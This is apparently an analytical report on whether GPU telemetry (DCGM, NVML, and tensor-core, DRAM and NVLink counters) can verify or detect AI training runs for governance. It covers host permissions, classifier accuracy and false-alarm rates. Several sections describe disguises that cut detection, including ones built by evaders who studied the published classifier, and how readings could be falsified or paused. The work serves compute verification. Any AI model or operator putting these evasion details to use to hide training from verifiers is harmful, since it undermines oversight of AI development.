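Elsewhere, users have to ask for DCGM to be turned off when they submit a job. The Ohio Supercomputer Center added a job-request option for servers with DCGM off on 14 March 2023, as it announced in *Nsight GPU profiler not working due to DCGM conflict*. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada also tells users of its Béluga and Narval clusters to disable DCGM at submission, in *Using GPUs with Slurm*.

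Some centres also require users to reserve an entire server. According to *GPU Programming*, TU Dresden lets users switch off its monitoring system only if they have exclusive access to the server. The Korean centre KISTI requires both an exclusive server and a special scheduler option. Its *NVIDIA GPU Profiling* explains that profiling involves changing the server's settings, and warns that users may wait longer for a whole server to become free.

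An operator can also show users the readings. In NVIDIA Run:ai, software for managing GPU clusters, an administrator can turn on a display of DCGM's averages for each workload and each server, which is off by default, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*. With the display on, an auditor with a suitable account could follow a job without running monitoring software on the machine.

### The hosts' reasons

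A host that rents out containers has good reason not to give tenants CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which confers broad powers, but hosts do grant it to software they trust. The eight-GPU server described in *[nsys profile] gpu-metrics-devices fails with "Already under profiling*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum from May and June 2025, runs its own DCGM container with CAP_SYS_ADMIN. A host might agree to run an auditor's monitoring container the same way if it could inspect the software first.

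Opening the counters for the whole machine avoids granting those powers but affects every tenant. Lium therefore rents out a machine with open counters only as a whole, and renters pay for all its GPUs even if they want to profile just one. NHR@FAU, a computing centre at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, applies the same rule to its jobs. ClusterCockpit's *Sharing HPM Metrics Between Monitoring and User Profiling* describes how the centre does this:

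1. A user who wants the counters adds a special option to the job request. The scheduler rejects the job if the user has not also reserved the whole server.
2. Just before the job starts, a script transfers access to the counters from the monitoring service to the user.
3. When the job ends, another script returns access to the monitoring service and restores the stricter settings.

The stated reason for withholding access is the risk of leaks between programs. The scripts mainly control access to CPU counters, which matter here because jobs can share a server even when they don't share a GPU. On NHR@FAU's Alex cluster, for example, each GPU belongs to one job at a time, but jobs from different people can run on the same server. ClusterCockpit advises centres with NVIDIA GPUs to extend the scripts to grant and withdraw access to GPU counters too.

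The whole-server rule is not much of a burden for verifying a large training run, since the developer normally occupies entire servers anyway. But an auditor running separate software on one of those servers would be a second party on a machine meant for only one. The auditor would have to run the software as part of the developer's job or ask the host to run it.

The need for a reboot is a weaker reason to refuse. Lium tells owners to change the setting only while nobody is renting the machine. Mark Saroufim's note for GPU providers, *Enable NVIDIA Nsight Compute Profiling for Your Customers* (last active in February 2026), describes the change as a one-time job on each host. A provider could do it when installing the machine or during routine maintenance, so the reboot is a serious obstacle mainly for a verifier who asks for access during a long training run.

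Competition for the counters is harder to avoid, at least on older GPUs. The user in the NVIDIA forum thread had an A100 on a server where the administrator had already opened the counters to everyone. Nsight Systems, another NVIDIA profiler, still could not collect GPU metrics because DCGM was using the same hardware. It worked only after the user stopped both the main DCGM service and a separate container that was also collecting DCGM metrics.

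Many hosts run this kind of monitoring without specifically choosing it. NVIDIA's software for running GPUs under Kubernetes, a widely used container management system, starts DCGM by default, as a user points out in *Question about GPU Operator (DCGM) relation ship?*. A host may therefore have to go without part of its own monitoring while an auditor uses Nsight Compute. The ClusterCockpit project considers this acceptable when one user has the whole server, but a commercial host that relies on monitoring to find faulty GPUs may disagree.

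Tests by Wassermann and colleagues suggest that the conflict may matter less on newer chips. However, TU Dresden has H100s as well as A100s, and its instructions make no exception for the H100s.

Some hosts may have kept the counters closed because few customers asked for access. Lium says that few GPU clouds offer open counters and that kernel developers are the ones who want them, mostly for NVIDIA's B200 and B300 GPUs. Verification would give hosts another reason to open them, particularly if a regulator or a large customer required it.

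### A cloud company as verifier

Unlike a tenant, a cloud company that runs its customers' containers can measure the hardware but does not know what the customers are running. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry* that an operator can find performance faults without knowing anything about the workload, because it has full access to the hardware's signals. Their system, Reveal, runs on the host and records about 150 kinds of measurement from the CPU, GPU, memory, storage and network.

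Reveal, which the team developed by studying more than 30 machine-learning models, added less than 1.5% to the CPU's load. On a cluster running a DeepSeek model, it helped the team find five configuration problems, and fixing them made the job about 6% faster. This is good evidence that a host can collect informative signals without access to a customer's code. But Reveal looks for unusual behaviour within a job and does not try to identify the job, so the results don't show that a host could recognise a prohibited training run. They also don't show what an operator could learn from the restricted counters, because Reveal takes its GPU readings from nvidia-smi.

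In the current version of the paper, Chen and colleagues add that users inside a virtual machine (guests) often cannot read hardware counters, such as the CPU's count of cache misses. This is consistent with Intel's account of the large clouds, but a verifier can learn little from it about who can read tensor-core or NVLink activity.

When several customers share a server, the host also has to work out which customer caused which readings. Chen and colleagues note that some hardware events cannot be divided among containers. This is less of a problem for the GPU's own counters if each GPU has only one customer, as on Vast.ai.

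The host largely loses its advantage with passthrough and bare metal. Once a GPU is assigned to a virtual machine, the host's driver no longer manages it, and DCGM on the host cannot read it. Vast.ai tells owners to stop their own background programs on the GPU before they offer virtual machines, except for one that its hosting software manages. The cloud company still has billing records, power meters and network equipment, but to measure tensor-core activity it needs software inside the tenant's system, which requires the tenant's cooperation. This is a problem for proposals such as *Governing Through the Cloud*, which rely on cloud companies to monitor large customers, because a developer that rents thousands of whole servers may well administer them all.

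Even where the host runs the monitoring, customers can often interrupt it. At NERSC any user can pause DCGM with a single command. At the Ohio centre the user has to request the pause when submitting the job, which should leave a record in the scheduler. A cloud company acting as verifier would probably prefer the Ohio arrangement, since it could check each gap in the readings against these requests and ask the customer about any gap without one.

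### An independent auditor

To read the counters, an independent auditor needs permission from whoever administers the driver. On a managed cluster or a container service, the host administers it. The host has the security and monitoring concerns described above but may have no interest in hiding what its customer is doing. On a bare-metal server or a virtual machine with its own GPU, the tenant administers the driver, so the auditor has to ask the developer whose claims it wants to check. The cloud company cannot grant access in the developer's place, even if it supports the audit.

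The auditor may also struggle to find out who the host is. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' review of GPU cloud companies, reports that RunPod customers complain that they can choose a region and either "secure" or "community" cloud, but do not learn which company supplies the machine. An auditor would have to go through RunPod to reach the owner who controls the driver.

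## How much can a verifier tell from the readings anyone can take?

An auditor without special permissions can still read a GPU's power draw, temperature, memory use and coarse utilisation. In the most extensive test of what these readings reveal, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier distinguished training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. It did worse when workloads were disguised in ways it had not been trained on. Where training is rare, even a small false-positive rate would make most of its alarms false.

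### The recordings and the classifier

The team read nine NVML signals once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, SM and memory clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. The recordings cover 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200.

| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 446 | Image classifiers, GPT-2, language models with up to 70 billion parameters |
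| Disguised training | 421 | Twenty families of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, image generation, speech recognition |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle GPUs |

Together the runs took about 117 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 10,000 GPUs gets through in 42 seconds.

The software cuts each run into 30-second windows that start 15 seconds apart and calculates 166 features from each. Most features are simple statistics, such as a signal's average, spread or highest value. Others describe change over time, such as whether power rises and falls regularly or how quickly memory fills up. A random forest then classifies the window by taking a vote among 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. A simpler model that only adds up weighted features reached 89.8%, so combinations of signals evidently matter.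 Window length hardly matters, since five-second windows gave 98.15%.

For practical use, the team divides the decision into two stages. The first separates machine learning from everything else. The second separates training from inference without using absolute levels, such as average power or memory in use, so that an evader cannot disguise training as inference by running the chip at levels typical of inference.

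### Why the leave-one-out tests matter more

The 98.2% comes from a test in which the team divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been tested. The classifier flagged 98.90% of windows from training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. All windows from a run stayed in the same group. But the collection contains about nine runs of each distinct workload, so the classifier's training data usually included another run of the same program. It also included examples of the disguises.

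A real verifier will encounter programs that nobody has recorded. Leave-one-out tests simulate this by removing a whole category from the training data and testing the classifier only on that category. When the team left out one undisguised workload at a time, accuracy averaged 97.6%, so the classifier handled unfamiliar programs well when nobody was disguising them.

Unfamiliar GPUs caused even fewer errors. When one GPU model was left out of training, the classifier's accuracy on that model was 100% in eight of nine cases. The exception was the B200, for which the paper gives 99.4% in its text and 99.80% in its table. These scores are higher than the headline figure, probably because the training data included many of the same workloads on other chips. They are good evidence that the classifier works on a new GPU, but not that it works on a new program.

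The classifier also needs recordings from a variety of chips. When the team trained it on one data-centre GPU and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90%, but classifiers trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

### Disguised training

Over five rounds, the team devised disguises, tested them, and retrained the classifier on what it had missed. Before the classifier had seen any disguises, it detected from none to all of the disguised training, depending on the family of disguise. Once it had seen examples of a family, it detected 100% of that family. Detection therefore depends heavily on whether the verifier thinks of a disguise before the evader uses it. The results for left-out families measure detection when the verifier has not.

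| Families left out of the training data, one at a time | Average detection | Weakest family |
|---|---|---|
| 14 families on a single GPU | 93.8% | 59.1% |
| 4 families on several GPUs | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 2 families whose evader had studied the classifier | 65.0% | 42.6% |
| All 20 families | 92.2% | 42.6% |

The multi-GPU result is the most encouraging for a verifier interested in large models, but it is based on only six variants. The overall average is less useful because it weights every family equally. An evader who can choose would use the family that works best, so 42.6% is a better guide to what a determined evader could achieve.

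Rahman and Tajdari's average for unseen disguises is 92.2%, not the 98.2% that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) give in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*.

The 42.6% figure is itself limited because it averages three variants that all used a light form of fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a finished model. That gap might be acceptable under a treaty that restricts only the largest training runs, but not under a rule that also covers fine-tuning, for instance to stop someone from removing a model's safeguards.

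### Can the detector stay secret?

In two of the twenty families, including the weakest, the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its software. The most effective of these disguises cut the earlier version's detection rate to 6%.

But an evader would not need to steal anything, because Rahman and Tajdari published their method and invited others to attack it. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding page for Rahman's next project, links to the code. A regulator could train a private version, but keeping it private would be hard under a treaty between rival states. A state accused of secret training would demand to know how the detector produced that result, and would have good reason to suspect software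 it could not inspect. Both sides would probably insist on examining the detector before they signed. The 42.6% and 87.4% results for informed evaders are therefore the sensible starting point for treaties.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) already assume this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their simulated operator knows the detector, its settings, its alarm threshold and the power meter's specification. The only thing the operator does not know is the meter's random noise. A verifier can also publish its method but keep its schedule secret, for example by choosing at random which jobs to inspect more closely. A secret schedule helps less with telemetry, since an evader can assume that someone is always recording it.

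Keeping the classifier secret is more realistic for a cloud company that monitors its own customers, because it doesn't need a rival's approval and can retrain the classifier whenever it likes. Customers could still learn from experience which jobs get flagged, and anyone with a GPU can practise evading the published version.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that disguises slow training so much that using them on a frontier model would be prohibitively expensive. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises against an external sensor, and these reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. A slowdown that large would seriously deter a company planning to train for several months on tens of thousands of GPUs. It matters much less for a small fine-tuning job, where detection is weakest, and a government with strategic reasons to train a model might accept the expense.

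### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose a verifier monitors a facility that mostly runs inference, and 1% of the windows it records contain training. Of 10,000 windows, 100 contain training, and the classifier flags 99 of them. The other 9,900 contain no training, but the classifier has a false-positive rate of 3.06%, so it flags 303 of those too. Only 99 of the 402 flagged windows, or about 25%, contain training.

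In general:

share of real alarms = (p × recall) ÷ (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

Here p is the share of windows that contain training, and recall is the share of training windows that the classifier flags.

| Share of windows that are training | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.4% of the alarms were correct. The share was this high only because slightly more than half of the test windows contained training, as the formula implies. A verifier looking for rare violations can expect a much lower share.

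The number of false alarms is also a problem. With a new window every 15 seconds, each GPU produces 5,760 windows a day, so a GPU that never trains anything would average about 176 false alarms a day.

The classifier gives a probability rather than just a yes or no, so the verifier can raise the threshold for an alarm. If 1% of windows are training, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11%, with no loss of recall, for nine out of ten alarms to be real. But raising the threshold is likely to reduce recall, probably mainly for disguised training, which tends to get lower scores. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would prefer a lower threshold, to miss as little as possible. That would be reasonable if alarms were easy to investigate, for example if the verifier could ask for the job's logs, but it would not work if every alarm meant sending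 inspectors.

### Why repeated windows are not independent evidence

A verifier could try to reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row. This would nearly eliminate false alarms if the windows were independent, because the chance of an innocent job setting off three in a row would be about 1 in 35,000 (0.0306³).

But windows from one run are not independent. Successive windows in Rahman and Tajdari's data share half their readings, and even windows an hour apart come from the same program on the same chip. If something about an inference job makes it look like training, the job will probably still look like training an hour later.

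In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to his own recordings. These classifiers use the current in a GPU's power cable, not NVML, but the same problem applies to them. One, built using examples of disguised training, detected all three runs in which training was hidden alongside inference, but it also labelled as training all 170 windows in which a model was only reading prompts. The other, built without such examples, mislabelled just 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the three hidden runs. More recordings of the same jobs would not have corrected either mistake.

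Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% false-alarm rate could therefore describe two different situations. If the errors are spread evenly, each innocent job sets off an occasional alarm, and a rule requiring several in a row would remove nearly all of them. If the errors are concentrated, about 16 of the 537 inference and other runs look like training from beginning to end, and longer monitoring would not help. Similarly, a detection rate of 42.6% might mean that almost every disguised training run is eventually detected, or that more than half never are.

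A verifier should therefore count errors by workload rather than by window, which makes Rahman and Tajdari's 26,496 windows closer to 160 pieces of evidence. It should also set the false-alarm rate for the whole period of observation, as Kimpson and colleagues did in their simulation of data-centre power. Their most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false alarm on one legitimate run in a thousand. Long observation clearly helps, but their simulated data may not include the unusual, persistent workloads that cause trouble in practice.

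Clustered errors do help the verifier in one way. If the same few jobs cause most of the false alarms, the verifier can investigate each job once, record what it finds and ignore that job's alarms afterwards. An evader could then try to make training look like one of the ignored jobs.

### Watts are not tokens

Rahman and Tajdari also expect detection to succeed because training requires more arithmetic than inference and so uses about three times as much energy per token. They argue that an evader can spread this energy use over time or train less, but cannot avoid it.

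NVML reports a GPU's power draw but not how many tokens it processes. A GPU that trains on 1,000 tokens a second does about as much arithmetic as one that processes prompts at 3,000 tokens a second, so average power may not distinguish the two. Rahman and Tajdari point to measurements from Microsoft's Azure cloud in which inference used less power than training. This is useful evidence about typical practice, but operators with enough requests to fill the chips could run inference harder.

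High power does not prove training either. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the power of an AMD MI300X running inference on a small language model and found brief spikes above the chip's rated power throughout each run. Power also differed greatly between processing the prompt and generating the answer. A single average would hide most of this variation.

The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computation a perfect power meter would be unable to rule out. Using measurements on A100s, they found a worst case of 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for the declared kind of arithmetic. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format.) This bound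 is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every unknown favours the cheat at once, but a schedule the team constructed still hid at least 0.41 of capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions, in which the verifier could rerun the declared work and observe the chip's operating state.

The energy argument is therefore more useful for checking a company's declaration than for detecting training when there is no declaration. If a company declares how many tokens its machines served, and the verifier can confirm that number independently, any energy use that serving those tokens doesn't explain becomes suspicious.

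It also doesn't explain why the classifier works. The stage that separates training from inference uses patterns over time, not average power. The paper says that a cumulative energy feature helped with some of the hardest disguises, but over a window of fixed length, cumulative energy is average power multiplied by a constant, so it contains no more information about tokens than average power does.

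### The NVLink explanation

The paper attributes the strong multi-GPU results to the classifier learning to recognise the NVLink traffic through which GPUs exchange weights and gradients during training. However, NVLink traffic is not among the nine signals. PCIe traffic is, but GPUs connected by NVLink normally send this data over NVLink, so little of it would appear in the PCIe readings.

The classifier may have picked up side effects instead. GPUs often draw less power while they wait for data from one another, which would create a regular rhythm. But one reading a second would miss or distort much of that rhythm. In Kimpson and colleagues' model of data-centre training, GPUs go through 0.5 to 1.5 cycles of computing and communicating each second. A sensor that takes one reading a second cannot accurately capture cycles shorter than two seconds, and a rhythm of 0.9 cycles a second would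 appear to repeat only every ten seconds. The detector in that simulation, which relies entirely on the rhythm, needed at least two readings a second.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier must have used something else, such as that slow wave or the way memory use changes over time. Its detection rates of at least 99.6% are valid whichever signal it used. But Rahman and Tajdari also expect training on larger clusters to remain easy to recognise because it requires so much communication, and their experiments provide little support for that. The prediction may well be true, but testing it would require a classifier that takes traffic data as input.

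### What the experiments leave out

Every run took place on a single server with at most eight GPUs, whereas frontier training uses tens of thousands. The team wrote all its disguises in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and did not test what an evader could do with custom GPU programs. All the chips were NVIDIA models released since 2020. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that AMD chips also have recognisable power patterns, but Jain's team was predicting how 18 workloads respond to lower clock speeds, not detecting training. The accuracy figures also depend on the readings being genuine, and an operator who controls the software could falsify them.

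The choice of innocent workloads may be a bigger problem. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference for many simultaneous users, which is the main business of many AI data centres. Such inference keeps GPUs busy for long periods, as training does, so the false-positive rate in a real facility could be well above 3.06%. The paper's categories of training also omit reinforcement learning, which might look more like inference. A cloud company could fill both gaps fairly easily by recording ordinary jobs on its own machines.

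No other team appears to have published a test of this classifier on its own recordings. The closest independent evidence from telemetry is *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper from the same machine-learning conference, ICML 2026. It describes a detector that learned only from the power readings of one GPU as it trained Llama models. The detector recognised the training of Qwen, a different family of language models, and placed inference much further from the pattern it had learned. It also placed the training of an image classifier far from that pattern, and the training of BERT, an older kind of language model, close to the boundary. So a second set of experiments shows that power readings reveal language-model training, but a detector that learns from one kind of training will not necessarily recognise every other kind.

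Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe and got results similar to Rahman and Tajdari's. On one H200, their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. On the hardest unseen disguise, which is of the same type as Rahman and Tajdari's weakest family, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Their probe took ten million readings a second, so a low sampling rate cannot fully explain the weakness. An extra rule raised detection to at least 98%, but they designed it for that disguise, and a verifier can write such a rule only for disguises it already knows about.

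## What is lost without NVLink, tensor-core and DRAM counters?

Without the restricted counters, a verifier cannot measure how much arithmetic a GPU has done, how much data it has moved through its memory, or how much it has sent to other GPUs over NVLink. The tensor-core counter is the hardest to replace, because a rule with a computation threshold depends on it. The DRAM and NVLink counters help distinguish training from inference, although some kinds of inference produce the same averages as training. Rahman and Tajdari expect that restricted counters would let their classifier detect more, but did not test this.

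### What coarse utilisation misses

Coarse utilisation records only whether any kernel was running. *Beyond nvidia-smi*, a talk summary from the open-source software conference FOSDEM, compares this to measuring highway use by checking whether there is at least one car on the road. According to the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, which documents a monitoring dashboard, the reading can also stay high while the GPU is stalled or waiting for other chips.

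A server generating text for one user launches kernels one after another, so its coarse utilisation can be close to 100% while its tensor cores are almost idle. A GPU training at full speed gives the same reading. Other unprivileged readings help narrow down what the workload could be, but each of the three restricted counters provides information that they don't.

| Restricted counter | Nearest unprivileged reading | Question that needs the counter |
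|---|---|---|
| Tensor-core activity | Coarse utilisation, power draw | How many operations did the GPU perform? |
| DRAM activity | Share of time in which anything used the memory | How much data did the work move for each operation? |
| NVLink traffic | PCIe traffic, rhythm of the power draw | How much data did the GPUs exchange, and when? |

The A100 does not support NVML's counter-based GPM metrics, so a verifier without permission to read the performance counters cannot properly measure tensor-core or DRAM activity on it. On an H100, what such a verifier loses depends on whether ordinary users can read GPM metrics, which is still unsettled.

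### Tensor cores: how much arithmetic?

Tensor activity is the share of cycles in which the matrix units were active. NVIDIA equates a reading of 100% with issuing a tensor instruction every other cycle for the entire interval. A verifier can convert the reading into a number of operations:

operations ≈ tensor activity × peak rate × time

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, the 16-bit number format common in AI training, assuming the chip does not skip any zeros (the "dense" rate). At 50% activity, one H100 performs about 4.3 × 10^19 operations a day, so 10,000 of them reach 10^26 operations after about 234 days.

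Coarse utilisation gives a much wider range. If all 10,000 GPUs showed 100% utilisation for those 234 days, the verifier would know only that they had performed somewhere between almost nothing and 2 × 10^26 operations. Power draw would narrow the range, although the operator can change how much energy each operation uses.

The number format also affects the estimate from the tensor counter. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second in FP8, an 8-bit format, as in BF16. If the cluster were training in FP8, the same 50% reading would mean that it crossed the threshold after 117 days, and a verifier who assumed BF16 would notice almost four months late.

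Separate counters for each format would fix much of this. The Kempner Institute lists DCGM readings for tensor activity in 16-bit formats, FP8 and 8-bit integers, some of them available only on newer chips. GPM has separate readings for half-precision, double-precision and integer tensor operations. Before relying on a total, a verifier should check that the per-format readings account for all the tensor activity on that GPU.

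Clock speed is another source of error, because a slower clock produces fewer cycles a second. In NVIDIA's own test of an A100, tensor activity was 93%. Given the chip's peak of 312 trillion operations a second, the formula predicts about 290 trillion. The test program performed about 253 trillion, so the formula was about 15% too high. A clock running below the speed assumed in the peak figure would explain the difference. If the formula were too high by the same proportion for the H100 cluster, the cluster would need about 268 days to reach 10^26 operations, not 234.

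GPM has this problem too. Wassermann and colleagues noticed that its tensor utilisation sometimes exceeded overall GPU utilisation, which should be impossible if both were shares of the same time. They had already traced a similar oddity in the SM readings to changes in clock speed, and suspected the same cause. Locking the clock would avoid the problem, but they advise against it because it wastes energy or slows the machine. A verifier can record the clock speed alongside the GPM readings, which needs no special permission. NVIDIA also lists running totals of active cycles among the GPM metrics, and these would make recording the clock speed unnecessary if they work on the GPU in question.

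Even an exact count of active cycles does not measure the amount of useful arithmetic. Tensor cores multiply blocks of numbers, and a program with too little data to fill a block pads it with zeros, which keep the pipe active just as real data would. Developers also commonly save memory during training by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them for the backward pass. Recalculating everything runs the forward pass twice, which adds a third to the arithmetic of each training step. The counter includes that extra work, but a developer who calculates the total from the size of the model and the training data would probably leave it out. Unless the rule states which quantity it limits, the developer and the verifier could disagree by a third in good faith.

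Despite these errors, a verifier who records the number format and clock speed can probably estimate a cluster's total operations well enough to distinguish 3 × 10^25 from 10^26, but not 9 × 10^25 from 10^26. With only coarse utilisation data, the verifier could not distinguish either pair.

A developer could avoid the tensor counter by training on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, but that is several times slower, and DCGM counts their activity too. The counter for double-precision arithmetic may be particularly useful for applying the exemption for scientific work in Shavit's scheme, because much scientific simulation needs that precision and AI training hardly ever does. The Kempner Institute's dashboard uses this counter to recognise scientific jobs. But an evader could run some double-precision arithmetic alongside training, so a verifier should treat a high reading as a hint and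 also check that tensor-core activity is low.

### DRAM: what limits the work?

DCGM reports DRAM activity as the share of cycles in which data moved to or from memory, a share that peaks at about 80% in practice, while GPM reports it as the percentage of the theoretical maximum bandwidth in use. A verifier should not assume that a reading of 40% means the same in both.

The closest unprivileged substitute for the DRAM counters is NVML's memory utilisation, the share of time in which anything was reading or writing memory. Like coarse utilisation, it measures time rather than amount, so it does not show how much data moved. The amount of memory in use does not show this either, because a program can fill 70 GB and then rarely read or write it.

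The value of the DRAM counter is clearest when a model generates text for one user. Take a model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. To produce one token, the GPU has to read all the weights, which is 16 GB. An H100 reads at most 3.35 TB a second, so this takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic is about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion in total, and the chip could perform about 4.7 trillion in that time. It therefore uses about 0.3% of its peak arithmetic. The DRAM counter would be near its practical maximum and the tensor counter near the bottom of its range. (Padding could raise the tensor reading to a few per cent or more, and a program that uses the ordinary arithmetic units would leave it at zero.)

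Serving several users at once makes fuller use of the GPU's arithmetic capacity, because the GPU reads the weights once and uses them to produce a token for every user. Serving 32 users takes 32 times the arithmetic of serving one, or about 11% of the GPU's peak arithmetic rate. At around 295 users, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic would take equally long. Real servers need more users than that to reach a balance, because the GPU must also read stored data for each conversation, called the KV cache. In a long conversation, reading this data can take up a lot of the memory bandwidth. Text generation therefore tends to remain limited by memory bandwidth, to a degree that depends on how many users the server handles at once.

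Training processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. A forward pass of the same model over 8,192 tokens requires about 1.3 × 10^14 operations, which take at least 130 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds. The backward pass requires about twice as much arithmetic and reads the weights again, so arithmetic still takes far longer. Training also writes and rereads a lot of intermediate results, so the DRAM counter will still register traffic, but the tensor cores should be much busier than they are during text generation for a single user.

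However, the model performs the same forward pass when it processes a user's prompt. A prompt of 8,192 tokens, or several shorter ones handled together, keeps the tensor cores about as busy as training does. A company that analyses long documents could spend most of its computing time processing prompts rather than generating answers, so its average readings could look like those of a company that trains models.

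The one remaining difference between training and processing prompts is that training updates the model's weights after the backward pass, which involves a lot of memory traffic and very little arithmetic. With Adam, a common method, the program typically reads and writes about 28 bytes for each parameter. If eight GPUs share the 8-billion-parameter model, each updates a billion parameters and moves about 28 GB, which takes at least 8 milliseconds. DCGM can take readings no more often than every 100 milliseconds, and GPM's minimum interval is about the same, so a burst of 8 milliseconds is easy to miss in the average over an interval.

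The DRAM counter can also help check a declaration. Suppose a company declares that a GPU only generates text with the 8-billion-parameter model. Even if the counter showed its practical maximum all day, the GPU could have read the weights at most about 14 million times, so a declaration of 20 million generation steps that day must be false. The number of tokens can be higher than the number of steps, since each step produces one token for every user being served. The calculation assumes that every step uses all the weights, which is not true of models that activate only some of their parameters for each token.

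### NVLink: are the GPUs training together?

DCGM reports NVLink traffic as an average in bytes per second, and training and inference can produce similar averages.

Consider eight GPUs that each hold a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model and train on different data. After each step they have to add up their gradients, which take up 14 GB in 16-bit format. In a ring exchange, a common way of doing this, each GPU divides its gradients into eight pieces of 1.75 GB. It sends a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After seven rounds, every GPU holds one complete piece of the total. Seven more rounds distribute those pieces to everyone. Each GPU has then sent 14 pieces, or 24.5 GB. In general:

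data sent per GPU = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × size of the gradients

where N is the number of GPUs. If a training step takes two seconds, the average is about 12 GB/s.

Inference can produce a lot of NVLink traffic even though it has no gradients. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the arithmetic of every layer and have to combine their results before continuing, normally twice per layer. Suppose the model has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, so that each token is represented between layers by 4,096 numbers, which take up 8,192 bytes in 16-bit format. With 64 exchanges per token and the same ring method, each of the eight GPUs sends about 0.92 MB per token, or about 9 GB/s at 10,000 tokens a second.

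The two averages are close, and would be equal at about 13,350 tokens a second. Both are small compared with the 450 GB/s that an H100 can send over NVLink. Training traffic can also vary a lot. If the GPUs divide the weights among themselves instead of each keeping a full copy, they have to collect the weights for both the forward and the backward pass, which raises the traffic by half, from 12 GB/s to about 18 GB/s. If they instead keep full copies but process eight batches before exchanging gradients, it falls from 12 GB/s to about 1.5 GB/s. A verifier therefore can't rely on a threshold in bytes alone.

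The timing is more informative. At full speed, the GPUs could exchange their gradients in about 54 milliseconds and then send nothing for almost two seconds. Developers usually start the exchange during the backward pass to save time, so the traffic lasts longer but still stops during the next forward pass. Tensor-parallel inference exchanges data at every layer. If the server produces 250 tokens in each step, it completes 40 steps and 2,560 exchanges a second. This traffic would look steady in any reading averaged over 100 milliseconds. Its level would rise and fall with the number of users, but not in a two-second cycle.

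DCGM's fastest setting gives 20 readings for each two-second step, which is plenty to capture the rhythm. The default setting of one reading a second gives only two, which is barely enough. Even the fastest setting is too slow if training steps take less than 0.2 seconds, as they may with small models. On older GPUs where DCGM has to alternate between counters, it returns zeros for some readings at high sampling rates, and a verifier could mistake those zeros for the gaps between bursts. This would not happen in NVIDIA's example of a T4, an older inference chip, because the hardware can read the tensor, DRAM and NVLink metrics together.

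An evader could also smooth out the traffic by spreading the exchange across the whole step or by running inference in the gaps. Rahman and Tajdari designed one disguise specifically to spread NVLink traffic over time, and their classifier detected it in every case, even without training on that disguise. But the classifier had no NVLink readings, so the result does not show whether a detector that relied on them would have missed the disguise.

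PCIe traffic reveals little about exchanges within one server, but it may be more useful in a large cluster. GPUs in different servers also have to combine their gradients, and they normally reach the network through PCIe. If the eight GPUs in each server first add up their gradients over NVLink, each GPU then shares only its eighth of the sum with other servers, sending about 3.5 GB per step, or 1.75 GB/s, over PCIe. A verifier without privileges might be able to see that traffic in the largest training runs, which are the focus of most proposals. However, nobody has shown that this works. The ordinary PCIe reading missed most of the traffic in the Aachen team's demonstration, and Rahman and Tajdari's experiments used only single servers.

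### When inference looks like training

Tensor and DRAM readings together give a rough measure of arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Engineers use it in the roofline model to work out whether arithmetic or memory limits a program's speed. Training usually has high intensity and text generation for a few users has low intensity, so a verifier might try to tell them apart with a simple threshold.

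Rahman and Tajdari tested that idea on an H100 NVL. Of 286 configurations that involved no training, 101 (35%) fell inside the range they had established for training.

| Kind of work | Configurations | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Language models processing prompts | 115 | Almost exactly the same intensity as training, in 32-bit format |
| Older image classifiers | 95 | Entered the training range with larger batches |
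| Language models generating text | 30 | Remained limited by memory |
| Newer image classifiers (vision transformers) | 19 | Entered the range even with one image at a time |
| Models in different number formats | 18 | The format changed the intensity, though the task was the same |
| Forward pass of a training program alone | 9 | The closest relative of training, without the backward pass |

The results support the calculations for the 8-billion-parameter model, in which generating text looks different from training but processing prompts may not. They also show that a verifier would have trouble even if the tensor and DRAM averages were perfectly accurate.

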